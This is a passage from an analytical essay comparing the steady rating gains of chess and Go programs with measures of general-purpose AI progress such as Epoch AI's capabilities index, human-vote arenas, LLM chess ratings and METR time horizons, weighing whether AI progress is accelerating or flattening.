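This is very nearly the Elo formula, with a benchmark as the opponent. If the slope is 1, a model should score 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, as 174 Elo points do in a game. The fit can also compare two models that have no benchmark in common, much as Elo compares players who have never played each other.

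The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, as in chess. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It notes that the index, like Elo, has no maximum. New results can shift a model's value slightly even if nobody has retested that model.

A given Elo gain multiplies a player's odds by the same factor against every opponent, but the effect of a gain on the index depends on the benchmark's slope. One extra unit of ability multiplies a model's odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2.

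A bigger difference is that models take tests that people have chosen instead of competing against each other. A game of chess includes everything that matters in chess, while the index covers only the skills for which Epoch AI has found suitable benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164, so an index with more software benchmarks might have reversed the order. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises their index scores without making them better at much else.

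Ratings of general-purpose models are based on little data compared with chess ratings. Epoch AI will rate a model with as few as four benchmark results. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 155.6, with a margin of error from 152.3 to 163.1. That range is equivalent to about nine months of progress at the recent pace.

Fogelson and colleagues point out that the index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as chess ratings do with the logarithm of playing compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better software reduces the training compute needed to reach the same ability by a factor of about six each year. Hippke's factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 works out to about 1.5 times a year, though it refers to playing compute.

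### Ratings from human votes

LMArena and similar sites rate AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo. A visitor types a request, two models with hidden names answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The gap between two models' ratings predicts the share of votes each will win against the other.

These ratings are closer to chess ratings than the ECI is, because the models compete directly. But a win here means only that a visitor preferred one answer, whereas the rules of chess determine who wins a game. Few visitors can check a long proof or a large program, and some may prefer the friendlier answer to the more accurate one.

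The size of a rating gap also depends on how well the judges can tell answers apart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect a 1% difference will nearly always hire the better applicant, who would then have a huge rating lead. If the employer notices only differences of 50%, they will often choose the wrong one, and the same two applicants will have only a small rating gap.

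Changes in what visitors ask have a similar effect. Suppose one model wins 80% of the votes on hard requests and 50% on easy ones. If half the requests are hard, it wins 65% overall and leads by 108 points. If the site then attracts more casual visitors and only a fifth of requests are hard, it wins 56% and its lead shrinks to 42 points.

The pool of models changes too. Some scales, like ArtifactArena's, keep the average rating fixed. If ten models average 1,000 on such a scale and an eleventh joins that is 220 points better than their average, each of the ten loses 20 points. Chess lists have similar problems, but their testers can still run a program from the 1990s to check the scale, whereas testers often can't run a language model after its developer has retired it.

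Vote ratings can rank models from the same month, but they are poor evidence of whether progress was linear over several years. The ECI doesn't include them because Epoch AI's formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

### General-purpose models at chess

Chess itself is a contest with objective results. A language model can play by writing its moves as text, although its developers did not build it to play chess.

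OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an early model released in September 2023, was surprisingly good at chess. Dionisopoulos and colleagues cite an estimate that it played at about 1,700, though it wrote each move without reasoning beforehand. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a list with results up to November 2026, gives it a rating of 1,643 after 118 games and gives GPT-4, a much more capable model in most other ways, a rating of 6.

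The list uses the scale of Lichess, a chess website, where ratings at this level are higher than FIDE's. For example, the list converts a Lichess rating of 1,996 to a FIDE rating of about 1,763. Several programs with fixed ratings anchor the scale, including one that chooses legal moves at random and has a rating of 400. This program has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games, probably because it never attempts an illegal move.

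In 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, held a knockout contest for eight general-purpose models. According to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating Grok in the final. A perfect score can't produce a rating, because the Elo formula turns it into an infinite lead. Google therefore planned a ranking in which every pair of models would play more than 100 games, according to its *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. The organizers, quoted by Chessdom, reported more than 40 games per pair, with text input only, no tools and no check on whether moves were legal.

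The winner, o3, was not very strong. The Lichess-scale list puts it at 1,334, about 300 points below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Google's next models did much better. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that by February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings on Kaggle.

The best rating among models on the Lichess-scale list was 1,643 for 26 months. It rose to 1,963 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and to 2,178 with Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later. The leader in November 2026 was Gemini 4 Carbon at 2,243, but that rating is based on only 13 games and has a 95% range of 2,038 to 2,449. The best rating has risen by an average of about 190 points a year since September 2023, around four times the historical pace of chess programs, but nearly all of the increase came within a few months.

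Successive models from a single company show even less of a trend. The table gives the list's ratings for OpenAI's models at the "high" reasoning setting.

| Model | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1,430 | 1,277–1,582 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1,072 | 882–1,261 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1,148 | 956–1,339 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 378 | 258–498 | 38 |
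| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1,587 | 1,416–1,758 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 61 |

GPT-5.5 was no better than the random player by this measure, and five months later GPT-6 Astra scored about 1,600 points higher. Chess programs took more than 30 years to gain that much. These differences are far larger than the margins of error, and at least some of them come from how well the models keep track of the board. GPT-5.5's first attempt at a move was illegal about once in every 36 moves, compared with once in every 200 for GPT-6 Astra.

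Thinking time matters at least as much for general-purpose models as for ordinary chess programs. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at its medium setting and 1,963 at its high setting, which costs about eight times as much per game. If cost is a fair guide to computing, the model gains more than 400 points per doubling of computing, which is more than the 335 points Stockfish 8 gained even at its lowest node counts.

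General-purpose models remain far weaker than dedicated programs. The list estimates Gemini 4 Carbon's FIDE rating at about 2,130, which would put it roughly level with the chess computers sold around 1990. Stockfish's CCRL rating is about 1,500 points higher. Taken at face value, that gap means Gemini would score one point against Stockfish in more than 6,000 games, though the two ratings come from different scales. The strongest anchor on the Lichess-scale list, a program called eubos with a fixed rating of 2,357, has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other.

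Specialized networks can reach a much higher level without becoming general-purpose players. Dionisopoulos and colleagues mention a DeepMind network with 270 million parameters that reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on Lichess without any search. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) describes Queen, a language model rated 2,697. Queen contains a network from Leela Chess Zero that is rated 2,987 by itself. When Queen's developers removed that network, the remaining language model lost all 32 of its games and its rating fell to 514.

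A fixed test of chess skill would be easier to add to an index, but its scores might not match ratings closely. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), five people each tried 20 positions that had a single best move. Players rated 2,035 and 2,400 both solved 75% of them, while a player rated 2,265 solved 50%. With so few puzzles, luck could explain why the scores didn't follow the ratings. As of December 2025, no leading model had reached 40% on the full set of 100.

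### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most direct attempt to find the shape of the curve for general-purpose models. It uses four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time
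- an index of several mathematics benchmarks, fitted in much the same way as the ECI
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from slowest to fastest implied growth. In the formulas, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
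| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or two with a break between them |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024.

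A curve with more constants nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, measured the errors on the models that came next, then added one more observation and repeated. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out single observations or short stretches of data changed which curve predicted best. It repeated everything with four ways of choosing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies, and the broad conclusions stayed the same.

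Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine how fast growth is speeding up.

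A single line fitted WeirdML V2 best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training them for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much. It also says the reasoning split doesn't isolate a cause, because developers began using more computing for each answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time. The split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody in 2023 would have known to include it among the candidates.

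Other estimates from Epoch AI give a similar picture, but the timing is less certain. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The scores Lee reports fit this, since GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 16 points higher. But when Epoch AI searched each record for a single break, it dated the ECI's to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The break in METR's time horizon comes in October 2024 and is smaller, with a speedup of 40% compared with 90% for the ECI.

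Chess and Go ratings have followed straighter trends than this index, at least over long periods. Excluding the initial jump, two years of gaining 14 points a year instead of 6 put the index 16 points above its old trend, equal to 2.7 years of progress at the earlier rate. The biggest jump on the SSDF chess list equaled about four years of progress, so the index's departure from trend is not unusually large so far. Unlike the index, however, chess returned to its trend. Go programs are a closer parallel, because they hardly improved from 2000 to 2006 and then gained about a stone a year once Monte Carlo tree search arrived.

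Four years is also a short record. Someone who saw only the SSDF ratings from 2005 to 2008 would have concluded that progress in chess programs was accelerating, while someone who saw only the ratings from 2009 to 2012 would have concluded that it had stopped.

### Does ability have a natural scale?

Lewis objects that claims about acceleration need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of ability, and that no such scale exists for AI in general. For example, when Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Progress of 14 points a year is therefore a straight line on a graph of the ECI and an exponential that doubles about every four months on a graph of the time horizon. Lewis regards the two graphs as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. Chess has the same ambiguity between Elo and Bradley–Terry strength.

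Taking either axis literally leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to the time horizon, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The ECI avoids such results, but the even spacing of its units comes from its S-shaped formula, not from the data. A formula with a straight middle section and flat ends fits the benchmark scores just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped formula.

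Lewis also suggests that the tests could explain the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they suit reasoning models. Benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score. The ECI's formula corrects for this only if every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape. METR's task collection has a similar change in task type. About the easiest quarter of its tasks are single software actions and most of the rest are longer projects, and the trend bends upward roughly where models pass from one group to the other.

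If Lewis is right, the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it looks, and the mathematics index adds little because it shares benchmarks with the ECI. Lewis's explanation also implies that WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with a fairly low slope, should show no bend. But Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive," because a real acceleration would leave the same pattern. Refitting the index with only the older or only the newer benchmarks might help, but Lewis did not try it because the data are already so sparse that noise could hide any change in trend.

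The objection applies less to scales defined in terms of results. Lewis accepts that Bradley–Terry strength is a true scale of winning odds, with a real zero and real multiples, and that being good at a game is almost the same as winning it. Similarly, an ECI value predicts a score on each benchmark, and a time horizon predicts how often a model will finish tasks of a given length. People can check these predictions without agreeing on what general ability is. But a model with twice the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

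Some comparisons also hold on any axis, because stretching or squeezing a scale can bend a straight line but can't change how long models took to get from one level to another. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 10 points in about nine months and other models in 20 months. If both kinds crossed the same range, reasoning models improved faster, whatever the scale. A change in the mix of tests could still produce a false difference, so this comparison answers Lewis's point about the axis but not the one about new benchmarks.

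A scale's usefulness depends on what people want from a model. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code after every few hours of work and wants as few errors as possible, so further progress matters less as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants the model to handle the longest possible task with a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit. Neither engineer can rely on the ECI alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI values, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

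## How far the argument from games to general-purpose AI holds

The case for expecting steady progress in general-purpose AI because game programs improved steadily has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Game programs grew stronger at a fairly steady pace for decades.
2. They did so because computing power and software efficiency grew exponentially.
3. General-purpose AI turns computing and software into ability in a similar way.
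4. Computing and software will keep growing exponentially.
5. General-purpose AI should therefore keep improving at a steady pace.

The ratings support the first premise well for chess, at least over periods of a decade or more, and less well for Go. The next three premises each face a serious objection. The conclusion also assumes that chess is a fair example of how technologies improve, not one that researchers chose for its smooth record.

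### Computing, software and people

Unlike buying computing power, improving software requires new discoveries, and the second premise leaves out the research effort needed to make them. The number of daily Stockfish tests grew by 23% a year, so ratings may have risen steadily partly because research effort rose too.

Thompson and colleagues considered labor as an input and dropped it. In their general equation, output depends on labor, ordinary capital, computing power and a productivity multiplier. They argue that computing power and productivity grew so much faster than labor and capital that changes in labor hardly matter. Their example is the US weather agency, whose staff shrank from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015 while its forecasts got better. The assumption suits an agency with a stable staff but fits Go poorly, because DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on a problem that mostly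 individuals and pairs had worked on before.

Counting research effort as another input doesn't refute the second premise, because matches on equal hardware and tests with longer thinking times show directly that better software and more computing both raise ratings. But the fourth premise would then also require research effort to keep growing.

### The same kind of curve

The best evidence for the third premise is the shape of the curves relating computing to ability. In games, strength on the Bradley–Terry scale grows as a power of computing. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, also seems to grow as a power of training compute, and they describe a simple mechanism that would produce this.

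Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one wrong with probability ε. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

A model that makes an error in 1% of steps can complete a 69-step task half the time. If its error rate falls to 0.5%, it can complete a 138-step task equally often. Error rates usually fall as a power of training compute, so the length of task a model can complete also rises as a power of compute.

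The exponents are very different, though. On the historical line for chess, doubling a program's strength takes about three times the computing. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a language model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. If tasks divide into equal, independent steps, doubling the length of task a model can complete would also take 90 times the compute. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length has doubled about every 196 days, which is too fast for growth in training compute alone to explain at that rate. Either better software and new kinds of training produced most of the improvement, or real tasks don't divide into equal, independent steps. A forecaster could be right that the two curves have the same form and still be badly wrong about the pace.

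### Practice and scoring

The main objection to the third premise is that a model can't practice open-ended tasks the way a program practices chess. Chess has fixed rules that determine who won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, and its developers pay only for the computing. Nobody can score a business plan or a history essay that exactly, so a model can't generate unlimited practice with reliable grades.

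Developers of general-purpose models have to pay for much of that practice. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, and that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, has had more than $1 billion in revenue. Some of the developers' spending goes to reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way to score the results. AlphaZero needed only one environment per game, and the rules of the game supplied it.

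joelbkr, in *Straight lines on graphs*, gives a reply. The author, who works on METR's time horizons, starts from the assumption that AI's level differs greatly between areas but its rate of improvement does not. The evidence is a comparison by two colleagues, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng. Models were much worse at operating a computer by looking at the screen than at other kinds of task, yet their time horizons grew at a strikingly similar rate. joelbkr doesn't take the rule literally, but expects writing quality and research judgment to improve at a similar pace too, with a doubling every three to seven months.

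If that is right, a lack of exact scoring lowers a model's performance on a task but doesn't slow its improvement. However, a study of time horizons can include only tasks that somebody has found a way to score. It can't show what happens on the tasks that are hardest to score, which are where general-purpose AI differs most from games.

### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is closer to a game than most work is. A computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, or check a formal proof line by line. Programming comes fairly close, although code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. If exact scoring matters, models should have improved faster in these areas than elsewhere.

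The evidence from 2026 partly fits the argument. In April, Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration in its mathematics index, which combines results from school competition problems and the much harder FrontierMath. But it found none in WeirdML V2, even though a computer can score that benchmark too. Developers had not been training models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, so automatic scoring evidently isn't enough without training for the task. Similarly, in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, though computers can check many answers in both fields.

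joelbkr has an explanation for this pattern. Initial training on large amounts of text improves a model at almost everything. Later training improves it mainly at the problems its developer chose, because building practice tasks for every kind of work costs too much and the gains carry over only partly. Companies choose the fields where they expect the best return. On this account, models advanced quickly in mathematics for much the same reason that programs advanced in chess, since people with large resources concentrated on a problem they could score exactly.

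Even in mathematics, the comparison with games has limits. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay at about the right difficulty. Mathematics has no opponent to do this, and a model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves, so people or another model must keep supplying problems in between. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but it provides no measure of whether the theorem was worth proving.

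joelbkr also warns that the same convenience affects the tests. Evaluators need tasks that a computer can check cheaply, and so do the people who train the models, so the two sets of tasks have grown more alike. The measured progress is real, but it covers a narrowing share of what people do, and a more representative set of tasks would probably show a shallower slope. Rapid gains in mathematics are therefore good evidence about other checkable fields and much weaker evidence about the rest.

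### What happens if computing slows down

The computing power used by chess programs grew by 38% a year, doubling about every 26 months. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, it would double about every 24 months, so chess programmers could get nearly all their growth by replacing old computers with new ones at a similar price. In Go, according to Thompson and colleagues, computing power has doubled about every year since 1990.

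The computing used to train AI systems has grown much faster than the computing used by chess programs. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the training compute of typical notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022, or roughly quadrupled each year. The computing used by chess programs took about 60 years to grow a hundred-million-fold. At four times a year, the same growth would take about 13 years.

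Hardware that doubles in power every two years improves by only a factor of 1.4 a year. The rest of modern AI's fourfold annual increase in computing power, a factor of 2.8, has to come from using more chips or running them for longer, and most of that costs money. Unlike growth at the pace of chess, this growth can't continue for decades on a flat budget.

When ability rises with the logarithm of computing power, the yearly gain depends on how fast computing power grows, not on the amount used. The table uses the historical chess slope of 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

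| Growth in computing per year | Rating points gained per year |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 146 |
| 2 times | 73 |
| 38% | 34 |
| 10% | 10 |
| None | 0 |

Progress slows if yearly investment stays the same, even if it is large. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of computing and adds one more each year. The total reaches two units after one year, four after three years, eight after seven and 16 after 15. Each doubling adds the same number of points but takes twice as long as the one before.

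Thompson and colleagues expect something like this in many fields as improvements in chips run out. Exponential growth in computing would then require exponential growth in cost, which few organizations would accept for linear gains. For AI, Fogelson and colleagues say that developers will keep increasing their computing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. So far it has, but nobody knows how revenue will respond to still larger models.

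The computing used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing at its early pace, even if developers' total computing budgets keep growing as fast as before. Developers could increase it very quickly at first because it was a small share of the total. If that share starts at 1% and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100% after two years, and from then on computing for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on the speedup in METR's data, predicts that the horizon's growth of about ten times a year will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

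Chess offers some reassurance that better software can sustain progress when playing compute stands still. On CCRL's list, where playing compute hardly changes, Stockfish gained 43 rating points a year between 2010 and 2022, although its developers kept getting faster computers for testing. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that language models improved over the most recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation.

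### How fast language-model software improves

Software progress in language models has been much faster than in chess, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and from a standard collection called Penn Treebank. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

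L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let the effective values of N and D rise exponentially with the calendar year, so that a newer model could reach the same error with fewer parameters and less text. By this measure, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

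That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only the initial training on text and its data end before reasoning models appeared. Like the chess regressions, it uses the calendar date as a stand-in for software quality, although Ho and colleagues include computing power in the same fit.

Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, used a more direct method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher listed the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier one, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The estimated yearly reduction in compute ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold across levels, with a median of 16-fold. An average with subjective weights was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

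A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result because their developers used enormous amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and got 44 instead of 57, with the median still at 16, and the commenter accepted that these models were not the main cause. The estimate has other problems, since developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models save on training partly by using more computing power for each answer. Scher's forecast was more cautious than the title, at 20 times a year with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

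The table lists these estimates alongside Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. The last row is Epoch AI's best guess, which includes all stages of training and has an 80% range of 2 to 50 times a year.

| Record | Reduction in compute per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2021, playing compute | 1.5 times | 19 months |
| Language models, 2012–2023, initial training | 2.8 times | 8 months |
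| Language models, 2023–2025, median of index levels | 16 times | 3 months |
| Language models, 2023–2025, weighted average | About 60 times | 2 months |
| Language models, overall best guess | 10 times | About 3½ months |

The highest figures measure how quickly other developers can match a result already achieved, which Scher calls catch-up progress. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier, because later developers know the result is possible and can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Chess has also had catch-up progress, such as when early versions of Stockfish closed the gap with Rybka.

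Software progress also depends on the scale at which people measure it. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer, the network design behind most language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating these results to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, though they tested LSTMs only at far smaller scales.

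Christiano wanted to separate out this kind of adaptation to bigger computers in chess, where Stockfish's advantage over Rebel also grew with the computing power available. In both fields, some of the software progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as computers get faster. That part of the progress would slow if growth in computing power slowed.

To see how much this matters, suppose training compute has been doubling twice a year and then slows to one doubling every two years, the pace that hardware alone could sustain. The table adds the doublings from compute and software.

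| Software progress before the slowdown | Combined doublings per year before | After, if software keeps its pace | After, if software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needs halve every 8 months | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Compute needs fall tenfold a year | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

If software keeps its pace, total progress falls by 43% in the first row and 28% in the second. If software depends entirely on computing, total progress falls by 75% in both. In a paper with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, joelbkr assumed that software depends entirely on computing and found that a slowdown in computing could substantially delay AI milestones. joelbkr now thinks this assumption may be too strong, and that models are improving so fast that they may reach remarkable milestones before any slowdown takes effect.

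### Has the curve already begun to flatten?

Even if the inputs keep growing, ability might level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025. An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so the fit implied that horizons would never exceed twice the curve's value on that date.

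The typical error of METR's exponential was about three and a half times that of the S-curve. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize errors in the horizon, while METR had minimized errors in its logarithm. Judging both curves by errors in the horizon favors the S-curve and gives most of the weight to the few latest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves on the data used to fit them. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and offer their curve as an alternative, not a firm forecast. A later version of the paper has a bolder title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

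Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that put a trend's flattening too early, because the next model released after the analysis did not follow the paper's S-curve. Understanding AI reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling is far from certain. The inflection could also still come later than the date the paper gave.

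Ge and colleagues' second forecasting model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies an AI model's basic ability by a factor for its reasoning training, and each follows its own S-curve. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

METR's data may not settle the matter, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index can measure more capable models, and GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was close to the index's recent trend. Since a steady rise in the index corresponds to an exponential rise in the time horizon, this score is evidence against an early plateau. However, the evidence extends only two or three months past the date when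 the forecasts diverge.

The shape of the curve matters much more for forecasting than for describing past results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, fitted four curves that described the existing results about equally well. The table shows when, under each curve, a model would succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person one month or 125 years.

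| Curve for ability over time | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (an exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

A commenter from METR pointed out that the first version of this analysis left out models from before 2024, and expected that most of the curves would not fit those models well. Adding them changed little, although a single smooth curve fit the bend in the trend around 2024 poorly.

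Astral Codex Ten recommends using Lindy's law when nobody understands what drives a trend. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that has lasted t years has a probability of x/(t + x) of ending within the next x years. If rapid AI progress began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within two more is 2/9, or 22%.

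The same rule would give chess programs an even chance of another six decades of steady rating gains, which is almost certainly too high. If Stockfish can already take even 1% of the points from any opponent, perfect play is at most about 20 years away at the usual pace. Astral Codex Ten also argues that knowledge of the process should override the rule. People can at least roughly estimate the limit for chess, but nobody has a comparable estimate for general-purpose AI.

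The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points produces exponential growth at first. Each time a curve levels off, the growth rate drops a little, and growth stops after the last inflection unless new techniques keep arriving. Astral Codex Ten similarly describes the airspeed record as a series of engine types that each reached a limit, until nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

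Chess followed this pattern for six decades, with new programs taking over as older ones leveled off. Go went longer without a new technique, and its programs hardly improved from 2000 to 2006. So the disagreement over AI is mostly about how soon another technique will follow reasoning training, which can't be predicted from a curve fitted to past models. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology.

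### Was chess picked because it was smooth?

A reader commenting on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argues that chess is a poor guide to AI because it was selected as an example for its unusually long record of progress, which exists only because computers took unusually long to master the game. A problem solved by a single breakthrough would have left no trend to plot. The reader adds that for some problems one paper has cut the computing needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while for others nearly all the progress came from hardware. Chess lies somewhere between, and anyone who uses it as a model has to explain why AI should too.

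Christiano agrees that board games offered something simple to try, so progress on them started early. But he thinks the smoothness comes more from measurement, because chess kept one scale throughout while researchers in fields such as image recognition kept moving to harder tests. He also knows of very few problems people cared about where a huge breakthrough came late, because researchers usually found the big improvements before the problem mattered much. He says machine learning also advances by "a slow accumulation of little tricks."

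He responds to the charge of selection by proposing to study more fields, and he offered to pay for similar work on factoring numbers or testing whether they are prime. Evidence from some other fields already exists. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as older solvers did on computers from 2019, so twenty years of better software helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. They also find that software progress in the fields studied so far is often equivalent to doubling the available computing every one to two years. Stockfish's 19 months is well within that range, so its pace at least looks ordinary.

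Ho and colleagues also cite a broader, less reassuring survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, which found extreme differences between them. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% improved faster than hardware did, while many others stagnated. A family picked at random would have had a good chance of showing hardly any progress to extrapolate.

Thompson and colleagues looked for the chess pattern in fields they chose for their economic importance. In weather forecasting, the average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing was associated with a reduction of about a third of a degree. This is good evidence that logarithmic returns aren't peculiar to games. But there was some selection here too. For oil exploration, they had planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because the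 other companies' records were too short or too erratic. For protein folding, they read about 200 papers, and only five contained enough information about computing to use.

Selection therefore weakens the inference from chess but does not invalidate it. It casts the most doubt on claims that steady progress is normal. It affects findings from controlled tests less, such as the shrinking gain from each doubling of thinking time, because those findings do not depend on choosing a game with a smooth history.

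### Three readings of the same records

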